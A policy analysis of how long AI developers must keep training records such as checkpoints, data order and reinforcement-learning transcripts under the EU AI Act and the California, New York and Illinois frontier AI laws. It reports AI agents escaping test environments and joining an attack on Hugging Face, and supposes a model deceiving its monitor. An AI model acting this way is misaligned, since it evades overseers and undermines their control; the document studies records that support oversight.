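If a developer stores only a checkpoint's hash, a thief cannot use it to run the model. This hinders auditors most, because a deleted checkpoint has to be recreated before they can examine it. If the developer keeps 100 full checkpoints and only the hashes of the 900 between them, recreating a missing one means replaying up to 0.9% of pretraining, or $900,000 for a $100 million run. The replay must also reproduce the weights exactly to match the hash. Testing each checkpoint before deleting it preserves some evidence about its behaviour, but only on questions that someone thought to ask at the time.

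Holding records with a third party makes it harder for the developer to delete or replace them quietly, and the records can survive if the developer closes. But it adds another organisation that can leak them, and both LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked through people the developer had given access to. RAND's SL3 allows no third-party service to have access to the weights. A custodian could hold encrypted files without the keys, or a share of the key without the files. The auditor would still need somewhere to work under either arrangement, since few custodians own enough processors to replay the training of a trillion-parameter model. The files would usually have to go back to the developer's cluster, where the auditor would check their hashes on arrival.

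**Scheduled deletion** removes the risk of theft once every copy is gone, but the developer can no longer test that checkpoint. Deleting only the optimizer state cuts a 12 TB checkpoint to 4 TB and prevents exact replay from that point, but it leaves the weights, which are what most thieves want. A company that does this for security gives up evidence and gets very little protection. Deleting helpful-only variants early makes more sense if the developer keeps the checkpoint they came from, the training data and their test results.

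If each file has its own encryption key, the developer can delete a checkpoint by destroying its key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. This also gets around write-once storage, because the file survives but nobody can read it. Splitting the key among the developer, an auditor and a custodian, so that any two can rebuild it, prevents the developer from doing this alone, provided it has no control over the other two shares. When the retention period ends, at least two of the three must destroy their shares, and anyone who kept a complete copy of the key must destroy that too.

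## EU documentation duties for general-purpose AI models

Anthropic's decision to preserve its final weights and OpenAI's recommendation to keep transcripts in write-once storage were voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, however, requires companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to document how they trained it, wherever they are based. The Act's definition covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which includes Claude and the models behind ChatGPT.

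These duties have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### The four duties in Article 53

Article 53 requires every provider to draw up technical documentation, including a description of how it trained and tested the model, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The provider must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

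The first two duties don't apply to a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The provider doesn't have to publish anything about the training run to qualify. The exemption is therefore open to projects like OLMo, for which Ai2 publishes far more than the Act requires, and to companies that keep their training records secret.

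Models with systemic risk lose the exemption and have extra duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Llama 3 405B's training used 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Kimi K2's pretraining used roughly 3 × 10²⁴, which is below it, although K2's full checkpoint is larger than Llama 3's. The strictest duties therefore don't always apply to the developers with the largest archives.

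### Annex XI, item by item

Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Its first section applies to all providers who have to write the documentation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) turns that section into a Model Documentation Form, with a field for each item and often a recommended length. The Code is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with Article 53, though signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

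The first section begins with a general description of the model. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists most of its parts: the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the release date and distribution methods, the architecture and number of parameters, and the types of input and output. The Annex also includes the licence. The Form recommends describing the architecture in 20 words and calls for the number of parameters to two significant figures. These entries describe the finished model and do not depend on what happened during the training run.

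Five more items cover how the developer built the model.

1. **Integration.** The developer describes the instructions, infrastructure and tools that another company needs to put the model into a product.
2. **Design and training process.** This covers the training methods, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of its parameters. The Form recommends 400 words for the process and another 200 for the reasons.
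3. **Data.** The developer gives the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, their main characteristics, how it obtained and selected them, and how it cleaned and filtered them. It also describes how it looked for unsuitable sources and, where applicable, for bias.
4. **Computing power.** The developer states the number of operations, the training time and other relevant details.
5. **Energy.** The developer gives the known or estimated consumption. The Form uses megawatt-hours and accepts an estimate based on computing power.

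The second item is the most useful for a trajectory audit. The Form's example is a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict the next word in one pass through the data with an optimizer called Adam, and then trains for ten passes on human preferences. An auditor would learn the order of the stages and the name of the optimizer, but not the learning rate, batch size, seed or code version, all of which are needed for a replay. A summary can also leave out details of changes made during the run. In six stages, Llama 3's developers lengthened the text the model could handle. A 400-word summary has room to mention this, but not the steps at which each change happened or the scores before and after.

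An auditor can also use the documented total for computing power to check whether training logs are complete. If the logs that a developer hands over account for only 60% of the operations in its documentation, some of the run is missing from the logs.

The Annex's second section applies only to models with systemic risk and has three items. The first is a detailed description of how the developer evaluated the model, including the results, criteria, metrics and method for finding the model's limitations. The second, where applicable, covers adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave, and adaptations to the model such as alignment and fine-tuning. The third, also where applicable, is the system architecture, meaning how the software components feed into each other.

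Safety training is one of the adaptations in the second item, so the provider has to describe it in detail. The provider does not have to keep the checkpoint from before safety training. Article 55 separately requires these providers to document their adversarial testing, track and report serious incidents, and assess systemic risks "including their sources".

### What the Code's safety chapter adds

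The companion chapter for models with systemic risk, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market. The report includes a high-level description of the training method and data, the reasons for judging the risks acceptable, who had input into the decision to proceed, and all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks.

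The chapter also comes closer than the Act to requiring raw records. For each relevant evaluation, signatories must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which can be full agent transcripts, as well as any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can later ask for more samples. This gives companies a strong reason to keep evaluation transcripts after release, because they could not meet such a request if they had deleted them.

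Five samples are too few to reveal behaviour that only a small share of agents show. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in OpenAI's July test. OpenAI has not said exactly how many it launched, but if there were 20,000, the attackers made up 3.5%. The chance that five random transcripts include at least one attacker would then be 1 − 0.965⁵, or about 16%. With 100 transcripts it would be about 97%. The duty to supply revealing transcripts helps only if the company has already found them. The samples also come from evaluations, so the chapter would not yield the training attempts that OpenAI used to trace its models' goblin habit or their probing in May.

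Two other provisions affect checkpoints. First, signatories must give independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists". If a company has deleted that version, it must provide whichever remaining version has the fewest safeguards. Second, signatories must protect a model's weights until they have published or securely deleted them. This rule makes sense as a defence against theft, but a company can end its security duty by deleting the files, while archiving them prolongs the duty. This gives a company that expects no audit a small incentive to delete. The duty lapses once a model is less capable than some model anyone can download, so the burden of keeping an archive falls as it ages.

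### Retention periods in the texts themselves

Article 53 sets no retention period. It requires providers to keep their documentation up to date but does not specify what they must do with old versions.

Article 54 of the Act requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Most of the leading developers are based outside the EU, so this rule applies to them whether or not they sign the Code. Providers of open models without systemic risk are exempt. Companies based in the EU, such as Mistral, don't need a representative, so Article 54 sets no retention period for them.

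Under the Code's Transparency chapter, a European company that signs the Code must keep earlier versions of its documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. It must also keep the documentation as evidence of compliance and protect it from "unintended alterations". The company can still change the documentation deliberately, as long as it keeps the old version.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March of that year, counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal from the market, whereas the final text counts them from its release. If a company releases a model in September 2026 and withdraws it in September 2029, it would have had to keep the documents until September 2039 under the draft, but can delete them in 2036 under the final text. If it sells the model for more than ten years, the final text allows it to delete the first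 version of the documentation while customers are still using the model. Few language models have stayed on the market that long, but the draft's rule was better for audits because it guaranteed that the documents would be kept for ten years after the last use.

Article 18, which people often cite for a ten-year rule, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as AI used in regulated products. Providers of these systems must keep technical documentation, quality-management documents and certain official decisions for ten years. The rule applies from December 2, 2027 for some of these systems and from August 2, 2028 for others. A hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic tool on a general-purpose model may have to keep the tool's documentation, but Article 18 does not require the model's developer to keep anything about the model's training.

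Article 18 also requires each member state to decide how the documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or shuts down before the ten years end. Article 53 has no such requirement for general-purpose models. The representative's copy may give some protection if the developer fails, but a European developer has no representative to hold one.

All these periods apply to documents about the training. Under these provisions, a developer could delete every intermediate checkpoint, the data-order log and the reinforcement-learning attempts on the day it finished writing the documentation.

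### Audit records against the EU texts

The table compares the records needed for a trajectory audit with both sets of rules. "Summary only" means the provider must describe the record but can delete it.

| Record | AI Act | Code of Practice | Nearest provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design choices and the reasons for them | Required | Required | Annex XI, training process |
| Totals for computing power and energy | Required | Required | Annex XI |
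| Configuration and code version | Summary only | Summary only | Annex XI, training process |
| Dataset manifest | Summary only | Summary only | Annex XI, data |
| Training examples | Summary only | Summary only | Annex XI and the public summary |
| Data order | Absent | Absent | None |
| Logs of the error at each step | Absent | Absent | None |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Absent | Absent | None |
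| Optimizer and random-number state | Absent | Absent | None |
| Scoring rules in reinforcement learning | Summary only | Summary only | "What the model is designed to optimise for" |
| Model attempts in reinforcement learning | Absent | Absent | None |
| Evaluation results | Required | Required | Article 53 and the Model Report |
| Evaluation transcripts | Absent | Required, as samples | Model Report |
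| Records of serious incidents | Required, if systemic risk | Required, if systemic risk | Article 55 |
| Hash of the released model | Absent | Required, where available | "Model authenticity" in the Form |

### Data order, worked through

A developer that shuffled its training data with a seed can rebuild the order from the seed, the shuffling program and the original files.

The documentation would have to describe the data and the training process. The order of the data is part of both, but neither item mentions it. A lawyer might argue that it falls under "other relevant details" of the training in the fourth item. However, the Form has no field for it, so a developer can complete the Form without disclosing it.

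A seed, a commit identifier and the hash of a dataset manifest would take up only two lines of the Form's 400 words, so length is not the obstacle. The Form already has a field for a hash of the released model, as evidence of where it came from. Writing down a second hash, for the training data, would take the developer almost no effort.

To get the order anyway, the AI Office would have to argue that it needed the log to check whether the provider had complied with the Act. That is easy if the Office doubts a claim in the provider's documentation that it filtered out a certain dataset, since the log and the manifest would show whether it had. It is harder if the Office wants to learn which data preceded a change in the model's behaviour. Its best argument would then be that a provider that cannot trace a dangerous tendency has arguably not assessed the source of the risk, as Article 55 requires.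 The provider could answer that Article 55 lets it choose the method, and that the Code's own measures for analysing risk rely on evaluations, expert interviews and modelling, not on replaying the run. Both readings are reasonable, and a provider that has deleted the log would risk little by defending its own.

The provider would then look for the seed, the program and the files. If it still had all three, it could rebuild the order and give it to the Office. If an engineer had since cleared the shared folder, the provider would accurately report that the order no longer exists.

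### Powers under Articles 91 and 92

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request, or answers it incorrectly or incompletely. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

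If the information is not enough, or if a model with systemic risk needs investigating, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission can demand access to the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model, up to "all levels of access granted to employees". It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what its evaluators do. This prevents the developer from using the logs to prepare for the evaluators' questions, but it leaves a gap in the records of an archive whose security depends on logging everyone who opens a file.

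When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which all signed agreements with OpenAI in November, have gained rare experience of a developer's internal records. Those agreements may count against them if the Commission wants help with OpenAI.

It is debatable whether Article 92 covers intermediate checkpoints. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that a checkpoint from the third week of training falls under this exclusion. The Commission could answer that the regulation entitles it to "all the elements" of the marketed model that it needs, and that an earlier state of the same weights is one of them. The Commission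 seems to have the better argument for a checkpoint on the direct path to a released model, but a weaker one for a side experiment. Enforcement began only months ago, so the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the July break-in, so the same exclusion makes it unclear how far the Act applies to that model.

None of these powers can recover a record that the developer did not keep. The Commission can require a company to hand over a file, and the company could be fined for lying about whether it exists. But if software deleted a checkpoint on schedule in March and the request arrives in September, the company can truthfully answer that the file is gone. The documentation rules did not require the company to keep the checkpoint, so its absence is not in itself an infringement. The regulation also does not give the Commission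 a rule like the one Brundage and colleagues propose, which would let an auditor draw adverse inferences. A company that deletes a file after receiving a request for it is in a much worse position, because it has failed to comply with the request.

The Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and apparent evidence of an infringement. The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market, but the wording allows other measures, which might include an order to stop deleting records such as checkpoints. However, the Commission would have to know about the problem before the relevant files were due for deletion.

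The time limit for fines gives a developer some reason to keep records. The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of its end if the conduct continued. Each request for information restarts the five years, normally up to a maximum of ten. A company accused in the fourth year of misdescribing its training data would want the manifest and logs from the first year to defend itself, but one that suspects its records would support the accusation has a reason not to keep them.

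### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August, European regulators depended on AI companies to grant access to their models voluntarily. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to an agreement on access.

The European Commission sent its first binding requests for information on August 29, less than four weeks after its investigatory powers took effect, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests asked about safety and security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data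 summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives "more than thirty" as the total for both sets, so the number of companies in the first set is unclear.

None of these accounts mentions a question about checkpoints, data order or how long a company keeps its logs. One possible reason is that the summer's incidents raised more urgent questions. Another is that the Act has an explicit duty concerning the use of outside evaluators but none concerning checkpoints.

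In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself. These would help most with finished models. The Commission could compare a model with its earlier checkpoints only if the developer had saved them.

On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' escapes from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told journalists she wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, how many were in Europe, and which models were involved. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission has learned of some from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Both companies had answered the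 August requests, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. She said formal investigations could be the next step.

A company can count past incidents only if it kept the transcripts. On November 6, a developer that deleted transcripts after 90 days would have had none from before August 8. Its answer would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face and the notes that agents left in May, unless someone had set those transcripts aside. Answers to the Commission's questions therefore depend on records, and developers decide for themselves how long to keep the ones from training.

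### The public training-data summary

The summary is the only part of the documentation that outsiders can read without requesting access. The AI Office provides a template for it, and the Form uses the same categories: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled web pages, users' data, synthetic data and data from other sources. One purpose of the summary, according to Mondaq, is to let copyright holders see whether a developer may have used their work and exercise their rights.

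A summary by source suits that purpose, because a newspaper publisher mostly wants to know whether the developer crawled its site. But an auditor investigating why a model began to deceive its users needs the individual documents and the steps at which the model trained on them, which a summary by category doesn't include. SmolLM3's model card had the same limit.

According to the Commission's second set of requests, more than 30 companies had published no summary a year after the duty began. This is probably an undercount, because the Commission left out any company that was discussing its missing summary with the AI Office. A compliance rate cannot be calculated without the total number of providers. The count also does not measure the quality of published summaries, and a developer could publish a thorough one after deleting every file it describes.

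A summary could still help an auditor if the developer wrote it from the final manifest and filed the manifest's hash at the same time. The auditor could then use the hash to verify the manifest and check the summary against it. If the developer wrote the summary from memory a year after the run, an error might go unnoticed, and under the Transparency chapter the developer would keep technical documentation containing the same error for ten years.

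### The case for light documentation

Developers have reason to keep training details secret and to want as little documentation as possible in the Commission's file. A list of data sources and the reasons for each design choice would be valuable to a competitor, and someone could steal any copy a regulator holds. Article 53 obliges authorities to keep the documentation confidential, including trade secrets. But the implementing regulation lets outside lawyers and experts for a company under investigation see the full documents in the Commission's file, under terms that bind them to secrecy. Those lawyers may be able to read a rival developer's documents if the file contains them, although the Commission can withhold or redact a document in exceptional cases.

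Documentation is also a burden for smaller companies. Thousands of firms adapt existing models, and under the Code a company that fine-tunes someone else's model documents only its own changes. Small companies may shorten their Model Reports. The Form limits most answers to a few hundred words, and the AI Office may ask only for what is strictly necessary at the time. A regulator can read a document of that size, whereas studying the transcripts from one large reinforcement-learning run with AI agents could cost tens of millions of dollars.

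The trade secret and cost objections are strong against sending full records to EU regulators but much weaker against requiring developers to keep them. Under Article 53, the documentation already stays with the provider until an authority requests it, and checkpoints and logs could too. Trade secrets would remain on the developer's own servers, where most of them already are, and the regulator could hold only a hash of the records. Cost is also a weak objection for the largest developers, because an archive adds little to the price of a large run.

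A retention duty would be too burdensome for a small company, but it could apply only to models with systemic risk, as the second section of Annex XI does. Keeping checkpoints without safeguards is a security risk, and they need more protection than a settings file. Data-protection law also limits how long a company may hold personal data in the training text.

The Commission could narrow the gap without a new law, because Article 53 empowers it to amend Annex XI "in light of evolving technological developments". An amended annex could require the technical documentation to include the hash of the dataset manifest, the shuffling seed, and a list of saved checkpoints with their deletion dates. The AI Office would then know which records it could still request and how soon it had to ask. The annex is probably a poor basis for a duty to preserve petabytes of files, because it only lists what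 the documentation must contain.

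## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Under the EU rules, most large developers must keep, for ten years, a description of how they trained a model. Laws in three American states cover many of the same companies but require them to keep much less. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the laws of New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All three rely mainly on published safety documents and incident reports. New York's first version also required detailed test records, but the state dropped that requirement three months after the governor signed the law.

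### What New York first required

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text. The act covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. They had to keep an unredacted copy of their safety and security protocol, with the date of every revision. They also had to keep information on the tests used to assess a model, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the testing procedure. Both duties lasted for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

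For a model released in March 2027 and withdrawn in March 2030, the developer would have had to keep the records until March 2035. The test rule would have let an auditor repeat a test under its original conditions. But a developer had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible", and although the attorney general could ask to see the protocol, the Act gave nobody an explicit right to see the test records.

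It also had no audit clause, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an item headed "Document Retention and Government Audit". An earlier draft may explain the heading. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but lawmakers removed this.

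### What the amendment left

Hochul signed S8828, an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article and moved the start date to January 2027. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* lists March 19 as the original section's effective date, so the stricter original rules may technically have applied for eight days.

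The New York State Senate's copy of S8828 contains neither of the original record-keeping rules, but one retention duty remains. A developer that redacts part of a document it must publish, for example to protect a trade secret, must describe and justify the redaction where it can and keep the unredacted information for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* mentions this duty in connection with transparency reports, which developers publish when they release a model, but the clause covers every document that the section requires, including a developer's published safety framework. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked in October, has the same wording.

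These requirements preserve very little about training. A transparency report gives a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Suppose a developer reports in a summary that a model failed 48 of 50 attempts at a task, but redacts the task's name. The developer must keep the name for five years, but it can delete the 50 transcripts. If it had left the task out of the summary, it would not have to keep either. S8828 does not state when the five years begin. If they begin on publication, a developer could delete the redacted text for a March 2027 release in March 2032, even if customers were still using the model.

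The attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. These grounds do not include failing to keep the unredacted information. The original Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first breach of any part of the section that contained the record-keeping rules, and up to $30 million for later breaches.

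### California and Illinois

New York modeled its amendment on California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Both laws have the same five-year rule for redacted information, and Morrison Foerster describes their frameworks and transparency reports as identical. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. Unlike New York's Act, SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which could matter for records because an employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that someone deleted logs after an incident.

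A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about the data they used to train generative AI, as the introduction to the California Legislature's *SB 53* notes. Like the EU's public summary, this documentation can remain available after the data it describes is gone.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions, thresholds and structure closely follow those of the California and New York laws, so its rule on redacted information is probably similar. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, which is required from January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

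| | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with over $100 million in frontier training costs | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Same as amended RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| What they must keep | Safety protocol with revisions, and repeatable test records | Information redacted from published documents | Information redacted from published documents | Probably the same as California and New York |
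| For how long | Deployment plus five years | Five years | Five years | Probably five years |
| Who may see it | Attorney general and homeland security division, for the protocol | Nobody named | Nobody named | An independent auditor from 2028, to the extent the audit requires |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
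| Duty to keep checkpoints, data order and agent transcripts | None | None | None | None among the main duties that law firms list |

Under the amended New York Act and SB 53, a frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama 3 405B exceeds the EU's threshold but falls well below the states'. New York also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers a developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Without a log of its computing, that developer could not show whether it had crossed the threshold. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue have to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but they don't need a safety framework.

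The findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) acknowledge that models the thresholds leave out, such as those from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may need further legislation.

### One incident under each law

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in February 2027 and releases it in March. The developer's software keeps only the ten latest checkpoints and deletes reinforcement-learning transcripts after 90 days. In October, staff discover that a copy of the model working inside the company has been sending false reports to the system that monitors it, in a way that makes a catastrophic loss of control materially more likely.

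This is a critical safety incident under New York's Act, whose definition includes deception of that kind when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer has 72 hours to report it. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, all of which the developer can provide without consulting its training records.

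An investigator then asks when in training the deception began. The ten remaining checkpoints all come from the end of the run, the last reinforcement learning transcripts were lost in May, and the data order may be unrecoverable. The developer has still complied with the Act throughout, because the Act required it to keep only the material it redacted in March.

Under the original version of New York's Act, the investigator could have repeated the developer's pre-release tests to find out whether they could have detected the deception. If they couldn't, that would explain how the model reached customers, but not how it learned to deceive. California's law gives the same result as New York's amended Act, except that the developer has up to 15 days to report. Illinois's audits would not begin until 2028, after the records were gone.

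New York's Act also doesn't require a developer to stop routine deletion once it has reported an incident. Stopping would cost little, and in this example it would save the last ten checkpoints and any recent transcripts of the model's work inside the company. Without such a requirement, the investigator would need the developer's cooperation or a court's preservation order to keep them from being deleted.

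The duty to report incidents depends on records. The 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer concludes that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company that deletes transcripts quickly has less evidence that could start this period. The definition of an incident is also narrow, and most of its categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception.

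### An audit without the records

In Illinois, an independent third party will audit a developer's compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which suggests something broader. A compliance audit checks whether the company did what it promised, while an audit of the model would examine how it behaves and why. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) emphasises the move from documents written by developers to independent verification. But if the records behind a document no longer exist, an auditor may be able to verify only that the document exists.

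In a bill before the New York State Senate (2026), Senator Gounardes proposes an annual check by a third-party verifier. The verifier would see everything the developer had submitted to the state, unredacted copies of its published documents and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The developer would have to keep the verifier's report for at least five years, and the attorney general or the state's AI office could inspect it. Failing to keep the report would carry a penalty, unlike failing to keep redacted information.

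Which records are "reasonably necessary" would depend largely on the developer's framework. If the developer commits in its framework to monitoring reinforcement learning for deception, the verifier has a good reason to ask for training transcripts and the monitors' alerts. If the developer commits only to testing models before release, the verifier can ask for the test results but would struggle to justify asking for the order of the training data.

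Suppose the framework does promise monitoring, but the developer has deleted the transcripts. The verifier could interview the engineers, but their memories are weak evidence of what happened in thousands of attempts. It could ask the developer to repeat part of the training, if the necessary checkpoints survive. It could test the released model, which might reveal the behaviour without showing whether the monitors had missed it. It could also report that it could not confirm the promise. The adverse inferences that Brundage and colleagues recommend would not help, because routine deletion isn't a refusal.

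In an annual audit, the auditor can list the records it could not find, recommend how long to keep such records and check the following year whether anything has changed. That advice would come too late for a model trained in early 2027. If the developer kept its transcripts for only 90 days, an auditor who arrived in January 2028 would find no transcripts from before October.

The frameworks could also require developers to keep records. Large developers in New York have to comply with the frameworks they publish, and California and Illinois have similar requirements. A company that wrote "we keep reinforcement-learning transcripts for two years" into its framework would make a voluntary practice enforceable. To weaken that promise, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's goal of central development records has a target date of January 1,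 2027, the same date as the New York and Illinois laws. A regulator could probably enforce that goal only if Anthropic stated it as a firm practice in its framework.

Developers have reasons to avoid such promises. Breaking one can cost up to $1 million for a first violation, while a company that makes no promise about retention risks no penalty for deleting the files. By the earlier estimate, $1 million would pay for about seven years of archive storage for 1,000 full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. The laws also require frameworks to cover the security of unreleased weights, which would include every archived intermediate checkpoint. However, a developer accused of making a misleading statement about risk can defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is much easier if it has kept the test results and transcripts it relied on. National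 Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* accordingly advises developers to keep an evidence file of evaluations, mitigation records, approvals and support for public statements.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and California's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Such measures could keep unqualified or dishonest auditors out of the market, but even a qualified auditor could not examine a checkpoint that the developer had deleted.

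### New York's new office and the Carnegie study

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, will administer the state's RAISE Act. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, joined in September (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on November 10 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

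When developers register, they tell the office who owns them, where their offices are and whom to contact, but they do not have to list their training runs. Large developers must also send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and the department's guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after each quarter ends. DIGIT might learn of a worrying model from these summaries while some of the model's training records still exist, but only if the developer has noticed the problem and included it.

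National Law Review's guide, from late November, describes the portal and the quarterly deadlines but no proposed regulations. DIGIT can write regulations, and the Act allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". DIGIT could require a follow-up report that lists the training runs behind the model, the records that survive and when others are due for deletion. A general duty to archive checkpoints would be harder to defend, because the Act mentions reporting and publication but not retention. Developers could argue that lawmakers had considered a broader record-keeping rule and removed it. DIGIT's best answer would be that it may also make rules "as needed" to implement the Act, and that it can't review an incident without evidence.

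Hochul has looked at other ways to strengthen the law, and has said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. A reviewer could most easily notice that a company has no retention policy by reading its framework.

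*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's Act already lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies. Sharing would help regulators recognise patterns across companies, but they would still be comparing what the companies chose to include in their reports.

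On November 10, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a long study of how to implement SB 53. Scott Singer and colleagues describe the problem behind the law as an evidence dilemma, in which rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and empowers government bodies to verify the claims. The study identifies early choices that will shape the results, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

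The study's reasoning supports a retention rule, because verification requires evidence that survives until someone checks it. Requiring more detail in the frameworks would be a natural way to make companies state what they keep. Its authors know the law and the industry well, but some now have a stake in the outcome. One works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

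### Federal efforts to override state laws

The state laws may not last in their present form. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws. But that December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. Mondaq's April analysis describes New York's Act as in tension with the administration's preference for one federal law over a patchwork of state rules.

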